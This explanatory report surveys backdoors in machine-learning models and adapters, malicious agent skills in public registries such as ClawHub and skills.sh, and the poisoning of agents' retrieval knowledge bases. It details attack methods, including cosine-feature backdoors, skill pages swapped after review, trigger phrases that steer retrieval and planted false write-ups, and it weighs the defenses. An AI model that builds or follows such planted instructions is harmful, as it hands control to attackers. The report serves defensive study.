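The main case is a network with one hidden layer, trained with random Fourier features. This method fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the layer after it. A dishonest trainer can follow the method exactly, using the client's data unchanged, and tamper only with the random numbers by hiding a pattern in them. Each unit in the first layer computes a cosine. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips its sign. The final decision depends on the sign of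 a weighted sum of these cosines, so it flips too.

Distinguishing the patterned numbers from honestly generated ones would require solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers consider hard enough to base new encryption on. A similar result for one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU units, another common type, relies on a different hardness assumption. Both backdoors are easier to copy than the signature version. In the cosine case, the same key works on every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can reuse the key.

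AICert was meant to certify that a particular program ran on particular data. This second result shows that such a certificate doesn't rule out the backdoor unless it also covers the random numbers.

The theorem is much less applicable to today's language models than its title might suggest. It concerns classifiers, and its stronger version covers only shallow networks whose first layer stays as it was initialized. Developers normally train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive that training. They call the result a proof of concept. The result shows what a skilled trainer could build, which may differ from the backdoors that attackers actually plant. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors created by poisoning training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because existing statistical methods can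 find traces of them.

### Removal without detection

If a buyer can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, the remaining option is to treat every model as though it does. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that shares two of the theorem's four authors, takes this approach. It compares the treatment to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none.

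The method builds on an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30 safely, the user chooses a random number, say 47, and asks the program for 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 83 modulo 100. The user then asks for 67 + 83, which is 50 modulo 100. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program always fails on 20 + 30, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

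The same trick works for a prediction model if the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the defender picks two other inputs that lie on a straight line with it. Each is chosen to look like a random ordinary input, where the model is usually accurate. The defender extrapolates from the model's answers on these two inputs to the suspicious one, repeats this many times with new pairs, and takes the median. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one applicant, or for everyone similar to that applicant, gains almost nothing.

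This is an advantage over a simpler defense in the 2022 paper, which is to add random noise to each input and average the answers. Noise protects only against small alterations, so an attacker who knows how much noise is used can make an alteration too large for it to stop.

The guarantee requires the supplied model to be very accurate. For a prediction from n features to be safe to within δ, the basic method needs the model to be accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs. With 50 features, a house-price model would have to be right to within $10 to guarantee a prediction within $10,000. A refined method eases this requirement only modestly, but it also prevents an attacker from pushing the average prediction up or down. It assumes that any noise in the true prices is harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to polynomial rules and to a class of yes-or-no functions that includes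 shallow decision trees. For these yes-or-no functions, the defender gets an entire clean model instead of one prediction at a time.

All of these methods assume that the task's true answers have a known structure connecting one input to others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every task with fewer resources than training a new model. If the answers have no structure, knowing some of them reveals nothing about the rest. Many facts are like this. For example, correct answers about other events would not reveal who first landed on the moon. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence, and extending them to a language model would require finding a comparable structure in good answers to ordinary requests.

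### Backdoored adapters

An inspector has less to examine in an adapter than in a full model, and the adapter contains exactly what the supplier added. LoRA, a widely used type, stores the change to a weight matrix as two thin matrices that are multiplied together. A 2,000 by 2,000 matrix has 4 million entries, but a rank-16 LoRA change to it needs only 64,000 numbers.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two ways of finding backdoors in adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The first runs the adapter on a set of test inputs and checks for odd behavior. According to the paper, this depends on including inputs that resemble the unknown trigger. The second measures the changes the adapter makes to 196 weight matrices, without running the model. Simple statistics of the size of these changes separated all the backdoored adapters in the study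 from the clean ones.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, obtained a similar result on three other models with two to three billion parameters. They described each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices, and trained a simple statistical classifier on adapters known to be clean or poisoned. The classifier correctly labelled every adapter in a separate test set. The clean adapters covered instruction-following, reasoning, question-answering, code and classification.

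These perfect scores may not carry over to a public repository. The detectors were trained to distinguish one research group's poisoned adapters from the same group's clean ones. A seller could train a backdoor in a different way, and a clean adapter for an unusual task might look suspicious. *PEFTGuard* (2024) addresses part of this concern with a public collection of clean and backdoored adapters. It reports that its detector works on types of adapter and attack that were absent from its training data, and that it withstood several attempts to evade it. These detectors might not flag an adapter that states a falsehood without a backdoor, because their poisoned examples are backdoors.

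### Reconstructing the trigger

Full models require a different approach. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model's files, which runs when someone loads the model, from a backdoor that the model has learned. Ordinary scanners look for the malware. Microsoft's researchers built a scanner for learned backdoors, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

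Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor, and the scanner uses this to find the trigger. Such a model often produces one of these examples, trigger included, when given only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. The scanner collects 510 outputs under different settings and picks out recurring pieces of text. It then adds each piece to ordinary requests and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the request, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs sharply from its normal answer.

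Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In a small model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, but other models were less sensitive.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) poisoned with backdoors that produce a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. AI News reports that the scanner also found working triggers for most of the models backdoored to write insecure code.

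The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only send requests to the model can't use it. It also assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples and has a fixed trigger. An edit like PoisonGPT's involves no poisoned examples, so the model would have none to reproduce. The signature backdoor has no fixed trigger because each input needs its own signature. The scanner only detects backdoors, so the buyer must still decide what to do with the model.

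Triggers based on meaning are harder still to find, since many different wordings can express the same condition. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify conditions such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internals. Although they already knew what the backdoor would do, they succeeded only with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a model that drops its safety restrictions when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method didn't recover the lines, and none of the prompts it produced set off the backdoor. But it singled out a group of prompts about role-playing an archaic character, which may help an investigator decide where to look next.

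## Malicious skills in public registries

Agents can write skills for themselves, but many users install skills that strangers published in public registries. These skills are readable, unlike a model's weights, but attackers still used the registries to distribute hundreds of malicious ones in 2026. Some of them passed every check the registry ran.

### How a registry delivers a skill

*Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares the main registries. ClawHub, which serves users of the agent OpenClaw, stores each skill's files itself. Publishers sign in with an account on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The registry skills.sh only lists skills kept in GitHub repositories (project folders), and its installer fetches the files from there. A skill joins the list when someone installs it with the registry's command-line tool while usage reporting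 is on, so there is no publishing step. In March 2026, ClawHub offered about 18,400 skills and skills.sh about 86,800.

An installed skill's scripts usually run with the agent's privileges rather than permissions of their own. If the agent can read the user's files, use a terminal and act in the user's logged-in accounts, so can the skill. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes that installing a skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity.

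A skill is mostly prose. An agent sees a short description of each installed skill and loads the full text into its input when a skill seems useful for the task. According to The Hacker News (2026), the agent then gives that text roughly the same authority as a user's request. If the text says that a helper program must be installed first, an agent with a terminal may install it without question, whereas a person could stop and ask why it is needed.

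### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first large campaign relied on this kind of instruction. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarizers and similar tools, and their professional-looking documentation listed a "prerequisite" that was malware. On Apple computers, the malware was a program that steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

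Published counts of the early malicious skills differ widely, mostly because they cover different dates and count different things:

- ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives a figure of more than 230 for skills discovered on ClawHub and GitHub between January 27 and February 1.
- On February 2, VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, reported "hundreds" of actively malicious OpenClaw skills.
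- Bitdefender, another security company, put the share at about 17% of the skills it analyzed from the first weeks, according to Unit 42.
- By February 16, Koi's own count had risen to 824. ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%.

Snyk (2026) reported the largest early number, 1,467 malicious payloads, in a headline on February 5. Holzbauer and colleagues write that the audit covered 3,984 skills from two registries and found critical flaws in 13.4% of them and security weaknesses, including hard-coded passwords for online services, in 36.82%. Since 36.82% of 3,984 is 1,467, the headline number appears to count every skill with a security weakness, including many with careless mistakes rather than malicious code.

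### A page that changed after review

ClawHub responded to the February reports by screening skills before users could download them. A demonstration in June 2026 exposed a weakness in any check of this kind. AIR, a security firm, built a skill called brand-landingpage that helped non-technical users design a web page with Stitch, a Google tool. According to The Hacker News, AIR made the skill look trustworthy by submitting it to an existing GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which are users' public bookmarks. The repository's maintainers accepted it after a few days. Stars belong to the whole repository, so the new skill immediately appeared with a star count that other people's work had earned. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

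The skill's files contained nothing harmful. Their instructions were for the agent to install a Stitch software kit by following the documentation at an outside link. AIR owned the link's domain, and the link at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into skills.sh, marked the skill safe.

After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page. The skill's files had not changed since the review, but the new page contained instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal could have used the same access to read files or enter internal company systems.

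AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of every one. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed these claims and that AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time.

An outside reader can confirm parts of AIR's account. The registry's listing, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows that the skill first appeared on May 2, has 27,500 installs, and belongs to a repository with 37,600 stars. These figures make a wide reach plausible, but an install count is not a count of agents. If the counter recorded one install per agent, AIR's figure would mean that about 95% of those agents then fetched the new page and ran its script, a very high rate. The counter also misses people who installed the skill by other routes. Only AIR has the record of which agents reported back.

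The scanner results are easier to check. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), a public audit dated April 23, rates a skill of that name as safe. The audit predates the listing's first appearance, so it may cover another copy, but that copy contained the same outside link. The audit mentions the link, attributes the address to the tool's vendor, and calls the installation a "standard setup procedure". The vendor was Google, but the address belonged to AIR, so looking up the domain's owner might have exposed the problem before the page changed. Another registry's page, Tessl's *brand-landingpage*, gives the skill 94% for quality and reports no findings from a Snyk security scan.

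### Clones that turned malicious

A few weeks later, an attacker used the same delay with real malware. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a campaign that copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose repository includes skills. On July 2, the attacker registered a lookalike name and cloned the whole repository. The cloned skills appeared on skills.sh on July 5. Their text was still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

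On July 11, the attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing. An agent that followed the guide would run a program that searched the computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker. The skills were on the registry's trending list that day. They stayed available until August 2. The companies that run skills.sh and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

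By then the counters for the whole family of skills added up to more than 1.7 million installs. This total can count the same user more than once, because the registry counts repeat installations and Zenity Labs added the counters of several skills that users may have installed together. For example, a company with 20 machines that each automatically reinstall six of the skills every day would add 2,640 installs in the 22 days from July 11 to August 2. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know the number of unique victims. Genuine installs of the clean version also helped the attacker, because the count carried over to the malicious version.

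The attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Outside monitors caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the skills lasted 22 days after they turned malicious. This may be partly because security researchers have watched PyPI for years, while skill registries are new.

A skill can also change when someone else takes over its repository. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on skills.sh and a smaller registry, SkillsDirectory, that depended on seven repositories whose old names a stranger could register. That person could then supply new content under the existing listings. Among the affected skills on skills.sh, the median number of downloads was 25 and the highest was 2,032. The researchers reserved the names to protect users and advised the registries to store files themselves, as ClawHub does.

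### Scanner results for 67,453 skills

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports ClawHub's screening results for the latest version of 67,453 skills, as of May 31. ClawHub uses three families of scanner. A language model then rates each skill clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the scanners' findings and information about the publisher. It rated 206 skills, or 0.3%, as malicious. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

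| Scanner family | What it examines | Share of all skills flagged | Share of the 206 "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and the reputation of files and links | 7.75% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 6.57% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Instructions and declared capabilities | 48.71% | 6.8% |

At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three agreed on only 468, or 0.69%. For each pair of scanners, Koc and colleagues calculated

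overlap = skills that both scanners flagged / skills that at least one of them flagged

The highest overlap was 10.4%, between static analysis and SkillSpector. Overlap is necessarily low when two scanners flag very different numbers of skills. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 and static analysis 4,434, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged. VirusTotal and static analysis disagreed much more clearly. They flagged similar numbers of skills, so their overlap could have reached 85%, but it was only 6.5%.

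It would be a mistake to read the true rate of malice from any of these figures. If a share m of all skills is malicious, and a scanner catches a share d of the malicious skills and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

share flagged = m·d + (1 − m)·f

VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of skills, but the share that was malicious depends on its error rates. If it made no errors, the share was 7.75%. If all its alarms were false, the share could be zero. If it raised no false alarms but caught only half of the malicious skills, the share was 15.5%. Estimating the true share requires a sample of skills whose true status is known.

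Agreement among scanners doesn't supply that sample, because they look for different things. SkillSpector's alerts warn how much damage a skill could do, and Koc and colleagues stress that they do not mean the skill is malicious. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer scored 100 because it uses the user's login session, but it openly discloses this, and ClawHub rated it clean. No scanner had flagged 24.3% of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious, and ClawHub based those ratings on other information. ClawHub's ratings are also automated, almost all by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Koc and colleagues don't treat them as ground truth.

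Results from the same scanner can also vary. In data that Holzbauer and colleagues collected around March, VirusTotal failed 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it scanned, nearly five times the share in the May snapshot. The registry grew greatly in between, and the two studies may have used different rules to interpret the scanner's reports.

### False alarms and missed skills

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that most scanner alarms were false. In their comparison, the share of skills that a scanner failed ranged from 3.8% for one scanner on skills.sh to 41.9% for one on ClawHub. Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

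One study argued that scanners misjudge skills because they examine them in isolation. A skill that runs system commands may look dangerous alone but normal inside a repository for managing servers. The study drew a random sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged as serious risks, then used a language model to check whether each repository's subject, code and documentation matched the skill's stated purpose. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) were in a repository that itself looked suspicious.

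This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but 0.52% is not the share of malicious skills. The study left out ClawHub, where Koi had found ClawHavoc, because ClawHub's skills have no surrounding repository to examine. An attacker can also choose the surrounding repository. The Paperclip clones were in a complete copy of a real project, and AIR's skill was in a popular collection, so both would probably have appeared to fit their repositories.

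The validation covered only 20 randomly sampled repositories. Two had disappeared, and two researchers independently judged the other 18 benign. With 18 clean results, the true share of malicious repositories could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The study had no labelled set of malicious repositories, so it couldn't measure how often context would wrongly clear a malicious skill.

Between February and May, after ClawHub had begun screening, Unit 42 looked for harmful skills that the registry had not blocked and found five. Two delivered password-stealing malware through a fake prerequisite, the same method that more than 300 skills had used in ClawHavoc. ClawHub's audit had passed one of the two. A third carried malware from the earlier campaigns in a disguised form that VirusTotal rated clean.

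The other two contained no conventional malware. One posed as an adviser on banks and brokers. Before answering any financial question, it fetched a list of products from the publisher's server and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without editing the skill. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for the launch of a new token, which the publisher could buy first at the lowest price.

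OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. They are direct evidence that a skill could pass ClawHub's screening and still be unsafe, but they can't establish how often screening fails because Unit 42 did not draw them from a random sample.

### Running the skill in a sandbox

A reviewer can run a skill in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no real harm, and record what it does instead of judging it by its text. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system called SkillDetonate to do this. They found that disguised versions of malicious skills often passed static scanners. They reason that an attacker can change how a skill looks, but to steal a password, the skill must still read the password and send it somewhere.

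SkillDetonate gives the skill to an ordinary agent and monitors the files, programs and network connections it uses. When the agent opens a sensitive file, such as one that holds access keys, the system returns a unique marker in place of the contents. If the marker, or anything derived from it, is later sent to an unapproved address, the system reports a leak. It also reports skills that write outside their permitted folders or install software from untrusted sources. If the skill creates new instructions as it runs, the agent follows those too.

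The markers let the system distinguish theft from ordinary work, since many legitimate skills also read a private file or use the network. When Ji and colleagues turned off the tracking, false alarms rose from 2% to 16%.

In tests on synthetic attacks, SkillDetonate detected 97% of malicious skills, averaged over plain and disguised versions. It detected 89% of those disguised by a separate method that Ji and colleagues had not designed it for. The 2% false-alarm rate is based on just three alarms in 150 runs, covering 50 harmless skills in three versions each.

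It detected 87% of real malicious skills. Ji and colleagues began with 703 and kept the 622 whose harmful behavior they could reproduce in the sandbox. If all 81 excluded skills counted as misses, the detection rate would be about 77%. Cisco's static scanner detected more of the undisguised real skills (98.6%), and Ji and colleagues recommend keeping static scans as a lightweight first filter.

If 100 of a registry's 10,000 skills were malicious, the sandbox would catch 87 of them at the measured rates and flag 198 harmless ones, so about 31% of its alarms would be correct. A person could still review the 285 flagged skills, which is much less work than reviewing the 52.8% of ClawHub skills that at least one scanner flagged.

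In most of the misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to observe. A different agent on a user's computer might carry it out. Other attacks failed because they needed a server that had shut down or an account the sandbox didn't have, and a few ran out of time. A skill may also behave well because it detects the sandbox, like the artifacts in a memory market that behave well only when the verifier tests them.

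Sandbox studies can miss the same malicious skills as static scans if they run only the skills those scans flag. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that one earlier project collected 98,380 skills but ran only the 4,287 that a static scan had marked suspicious. A skill with clean files, such as AIR's, might never have reached the sandbox. *Beyond Maliciousness* instead ran a sample that its researchers chose without any earlier risk signal.

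### Changes after the sandbox run

If a registry had run AIR's skill before the page changed, the agent would have followed the link, read genuine documentation and installed a genuine tool, so a verdict of "safe" would have been correct at the time. A run of the Paperclip clones on July 5 would also have found harmless skill text. A sandbox run covers only the files and outside pages that the agent encounters during that run.

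Version pinning guards against changes to the files after installation. The user installs one exact version, identified by its hash, and the agent refuses any other until someone has reviewed it. A user who had pinned the Paperclip skills on July 5 would have kept the harmless text after July 11. Pinning wouldn't have helped people who first installed the skills after that date, and it delays legitimate security fixes. Ji and colleagues suggest recording a hash during the scan and checking it before every run, but note that this would break skills that update themselves.

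Pinning AIR's skill would not have helped, because its files and their hash stayed the same. The pin would also have to cover the linked page. A registry could require publishers to include setup instructions in the package, or it could record a hash of each linked page and suspend the skill when the page changes. The second rule would produce many false alarms, since ordinary web pages change often.

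Rescanning can catch changes that pinning doesn't cover. A registry can detect changes to a skill's files in a GitHub repository and scan them immediately, but it isn't notified when someone edits an outside page, so it has to repeat the check on a schedule. With weekly scans, a change made at a random time would go unchecked for three and a half days on average. Zenity Labs found the Paperclip campaign this way, when it ran a new batch of skills through its own sandbox 21 days after they turned malicious.

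The computing time seems manageable. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, so one machine could run all 67,453 skills in the ClawHub snapshot in about 119 days, and 100 machines could do it in about 29 hours. But a scheduled check tests only what the server returns at that moment, and the page's owner can change it again an hour later.

Neither measure would do much about the skill that earned commissions on financial advice. Its product list was supposed to change, so a new list wouldn't look like tampering. SkillDetonate's rules would probably not flag it, because fetching a list and recommending a bank doesn't leak a secret or install a program. To detect the problem, someone would have to compare the advice with the user's interests.

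The Hacker News recommends that organizations pin versions, recheck skills after any change and give agents only the access they need. Limited access reduces what an agent can do when it follows new instructions on a changed page, but it doesn't prevent the page from changing.

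## False documents in an agent's knowledge base

Planting a false document in an agent's knowledge base may be easier than getting a user to install a malicious skill. Many knowledge bases draw on Wikipedia, news sites and other public pages, so an attacker may only need to publish the text where the system will collect it.

### Two conditions for a planted text

Most systems that answer questions from a knowledge base use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An embedding model converts the question and each stored text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The system then gives the language model the k texts whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

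In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker could pick a question in advance and make such a system give a chosen false answer, such as naming Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. A planted text has to meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval:** the text must be similar enough to the target question to rank among the top k.
- **Generation:** the model must give the false answer when the planted text is the only one in its input. A text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside others.

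The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a persuasive false statement might not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

The researchers planted five texts for each target question and set the retriever to return five texts per question. The smallest of their three collections had 2,681,468 genuine texts, so the poison for each question amounted to about one text in 536,000. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack succeeded on 97% of 100 target questions in that collection. It succeeded on 99% in the collection of 5.2 million texts and 91% in the collection of 8.8 million. In these tests, the attacker couldn't see the stored texts or query either the retriever or the model.

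The size of the collection gave almost no protection because the model received only five texts, and in the smallest collection 96% of those were planted. The risk depends on the poisoned share of the retrieved texts, which can be close to 100% even when the poisoned share of the collection is tiny.

Zou and colleagues also tested each part alone. When they planted only the question, the system always retrieved it but gave the false answer just 3% of the time. When they planted only the false statement, it filled 48% of the retrieved places in the smallest collection and succeeded on 69% of questions. But in one of the larger collections, the false statement alone succeeded every time, so an attacker may not always need the question.

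The attack succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time, against an agent that could search several times before answering. But ordinary tests would probably miss the poison, because on 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% and changed none of its answers.

Later attacks needed fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a single planted text per question is enough to manipulate the answers.

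### A trigger that controls retrieval

Like the PoisonGPT edit, PoisonedRAG has no trigger, so a tester who asks the target question will probably see the false answer. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) added a trigger so that the poison stays hidden until someone uses a particular phrase.

The attack targets agents that retrieve examples from a knowledge base or memory store and imitate them. The attacker chooses a phrase that gives any request containing it an unusual embedding, far from those of ordinary requests, and plants records with similar embeddings. Requests containing the phrase then retrieve the planted examples, while the agent behaves normally on other requests because they retrieve genuine ones.

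| Agent | Stored records | Planted records | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Health records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% |

The abstract of *AgentPoison* gives a poison rate below 0.1%, which is correct for only two of the three agents. It also gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the share of tests in which every retrieved record was planted (81.2%). The attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6% of tests. Chen and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by 0.74% on average, although individual results ranged from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 3.3.

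Even the 62.6% figure may overstate the attack's effect. In one version of the health-records agent, the reported rates imply the agent took the planted action in at most 11% of tests, but the paper reports a final effect in 68.9%. That agent answered only 32.8% of requests correctly before the attack, so some of the reported effects may have been ordinary failures.

### Poisoned Playbooks

An attacker who uses AgentPoison must get the trigger into a request. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studies a simpler attack on security agents, which look for weaknesses in software and work out how an intruder could exploit them. These agents consult public write-ups of similar weaknesses. The attacker publishes a write-up that looks ordinary but contains a false technical claim, and then has no further contact with the agent.

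Park and colleagues gave their agent a searchable collection of 8,651 security write-ups. They mainly tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and repeated some tests with GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The tasks came from three sources:

- Eleven "capture the flag" challenges, which are puzzles built around a deliberate weakness. They came from a Korean site and had little documentation in English.
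- Practice exercises with many public walkthroughs, which served as controls.
- Eleven real vulnerabilities in widely used software. Three were well known and served as further controls, and eight became public after the model's training data ended.

In some tests, the researchers gave the false write-up to the agent directly. In others, the agent had to find it through its normal search, and the researchers removed any correct write-ups that would have competed with it. Each false write-up took about 30 to 60 minutes to produce.

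A write-up counted as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in that write-up. The study reports adoption rates rather than solve rates, so it doesn't establish how many fewer challenges the agents solved. Adoption did change what the agents tried. Some dismissed a real weakness, some pursued one that didn't exist, and others identified the right weakness but used a flawed method.

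When the false write-up had no competition, Claude adopted it in all five challenges used to compare model families. GPT-5.3 and Gemini each adopted it in all nine of theirs. Across the wider set of challenges, the outcome depended on what evidence the agent could use against the claim:

| Type of false claim | What could refute it | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | Code or settings that the agent can read | Near zero |
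| Knowledge-verifiable | Facts the model learned in training | Varies between models |
| Runtime-dependent | The behavior of outside software or a running system | Near universal |

In one challenge, the agent retrieved the false write-up but rejected it after reading code that contradicted it. In another, the false claim was about how a system library interprets certain network addresses. None of the challenge's files showed whether the claim was true, and the agent adopted it.

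The results for real vulnerabilities were similar. Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about all three well-known vulnerabilities and adopted seven of the eight about newer ones. The exception was a claim about a flaw in the Redis database. An earlier model had adopted it, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific knowledge of how Redis works.

These results are weaker evidence for the three categories than they appear. Park and colleagues assigned the real vulnerabilities to categories partly by whether the model adopted the claim, so the near-universal adoption of runtime-dependent claims follows partly from the definition. A claim's subject also can't fully explain whether the model adopts it. The false claim about Log4Shell, a famous 2021 vulnerability, concerned a supposed protection in the Java runtime, but the model had enough information about the vulnerability to reject it.

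Some of the claims the agents adopted may have been checkable. The agents in the full tests had tools, but none tried to identify the exact software version in use or test the disputed behavior. Investigating more carefully could therefore help agents reject some claims that depend on the runtime.

### The weight of a single document

A simple calculation shows why one document matters so much when other evidence is scarce. By Bayes' rule,

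odds after reading = odds before × (chance of such a document if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose experience with honest write-ups puts the ratio in brackets at 19. An agent with no other information starts at even odds and ends at 19 to 1, so it should be 95% confident in the claim. If the agent starts with strong evidence against the claim, at odds of 1 to 1,000, the same document raises its confidence only to about 2%. A second, independent write-up of the same quality that contradicted the first would return the uninformed agent to even odds.

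The agent's trust in write-ups would be reasonable if everyone who published them were honest. An attacker can best exploit that trust just after a vulnerability becomes public, when there may be no official guidance or competing write-ups. A security agent also needs outside documents most at that point, because its model learned nothing about the vulnerability in training.

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* found a similar effect in agents that search for answers to very difficult questions. When researchers inserted a false document directly into the search results, the agents gave the planted answer to about 80% of questions. When the agents had to find the false document among more than 100,000 genuine ones, the larger of two models gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. The planted answers were mistakes that other models had made on the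 same questions, so the agents might have given a few of them without the false document.

The agents also searched less after finding the false document and reported more confidence in their answers. A user who relied on that confidence would have trusted the poisoned answers more than the unpoisoned ones.

### Simple checks

An obvious check for unusual wording is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Garbled text usually has high perplexity, but Zou and colleagues generated their false statements with GPT-4, and these read like normal prose. They found that a threshold low enough to catch most of the planted texts would also flag a large share of genuine ones.

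*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) shows that a perplexity check can perform well against a tester's imitation of an attack yet fail against the original. In one collection, a perplexity threshold missed every one of PoisonedRAG's own passages, even though a randomly chosen planted passage had about a 77% chance of having higher perplexity than a genuine one. This can happen when the passages with the highest perplexity are genuine, since only those exceed the threshold. When the researchers used PoisonedRAG's template to produce new passages for a medical collection, the threshold missed only 6.2% of them.

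Attackers can also train a model to write better poison. *Confundo* (2026) did this and produced fluent texts with low perplexity. Rewording both the question and the retrieved texts was the strongest defense in its tests. Zou and colleagues had found that rewording only the question reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate in the smallest collection from 97% to 87%.

Removing duplicates is even less effective. Zou and colleagues deleted every text whose hash matched another's, and the attack's success rate did not change, because each planted text had different wording. A looser comparison could catch texts that make the same claim in different words, but honest sources often do that too. *GuardRAG* (2026), a defense that looks for suspicious groups among the retrieved texts, can mistake genuine agreement for coordination, and it is less reliable when the system retrieves only a few planted texts.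 Neither method would find a false write-up that has no others like it.

A system could instead require several sources to agree. Park and colleagues found that retrieving more documents greatly reduced adoption when correct ones were available, but didn't help when no other document competed with the false write-up. An attacker can also publish several texts, as in PoisonedRAG, or make one text appear to have broad support. *ToxicRAG* (2026) plants a single document that cites several supposedly independent authorities. A system that counted those citations as separate sources would mistake one author's claim for agreement among several.

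The last simple check is to ask a language model whether the text is true. This works when the model's training data covered the subject, as it did for Opus 4.6 and the well-known vulnerabilities. But the training data contains no facts about later events, so the model can only judge whether text about them is plausible, and a competent attacker will write plausible text.

Park and colleagues had more success when they instead told the agent to separate claims it could verify against the available material from claims it couldn't. In five challenges with runtime-dependent claims, adoption of the false claims fell from 100% to zero or nearly zero. The agent marked them as unverified and went back to the source code. This works only if the agent has another source to consult, and labelling a claim as unverified doesn't reveal the right answer.

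### Answers from separate documents

A stronger defense has the model answer separately from each document, or each small group of documents, and then combines the answers. A planted text can affect only the answers from groups that contain it. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes one such system, RobustRAG, which takes a vote among the groups' answers and is reliable only if the number of poisoned passages stays within a limit.

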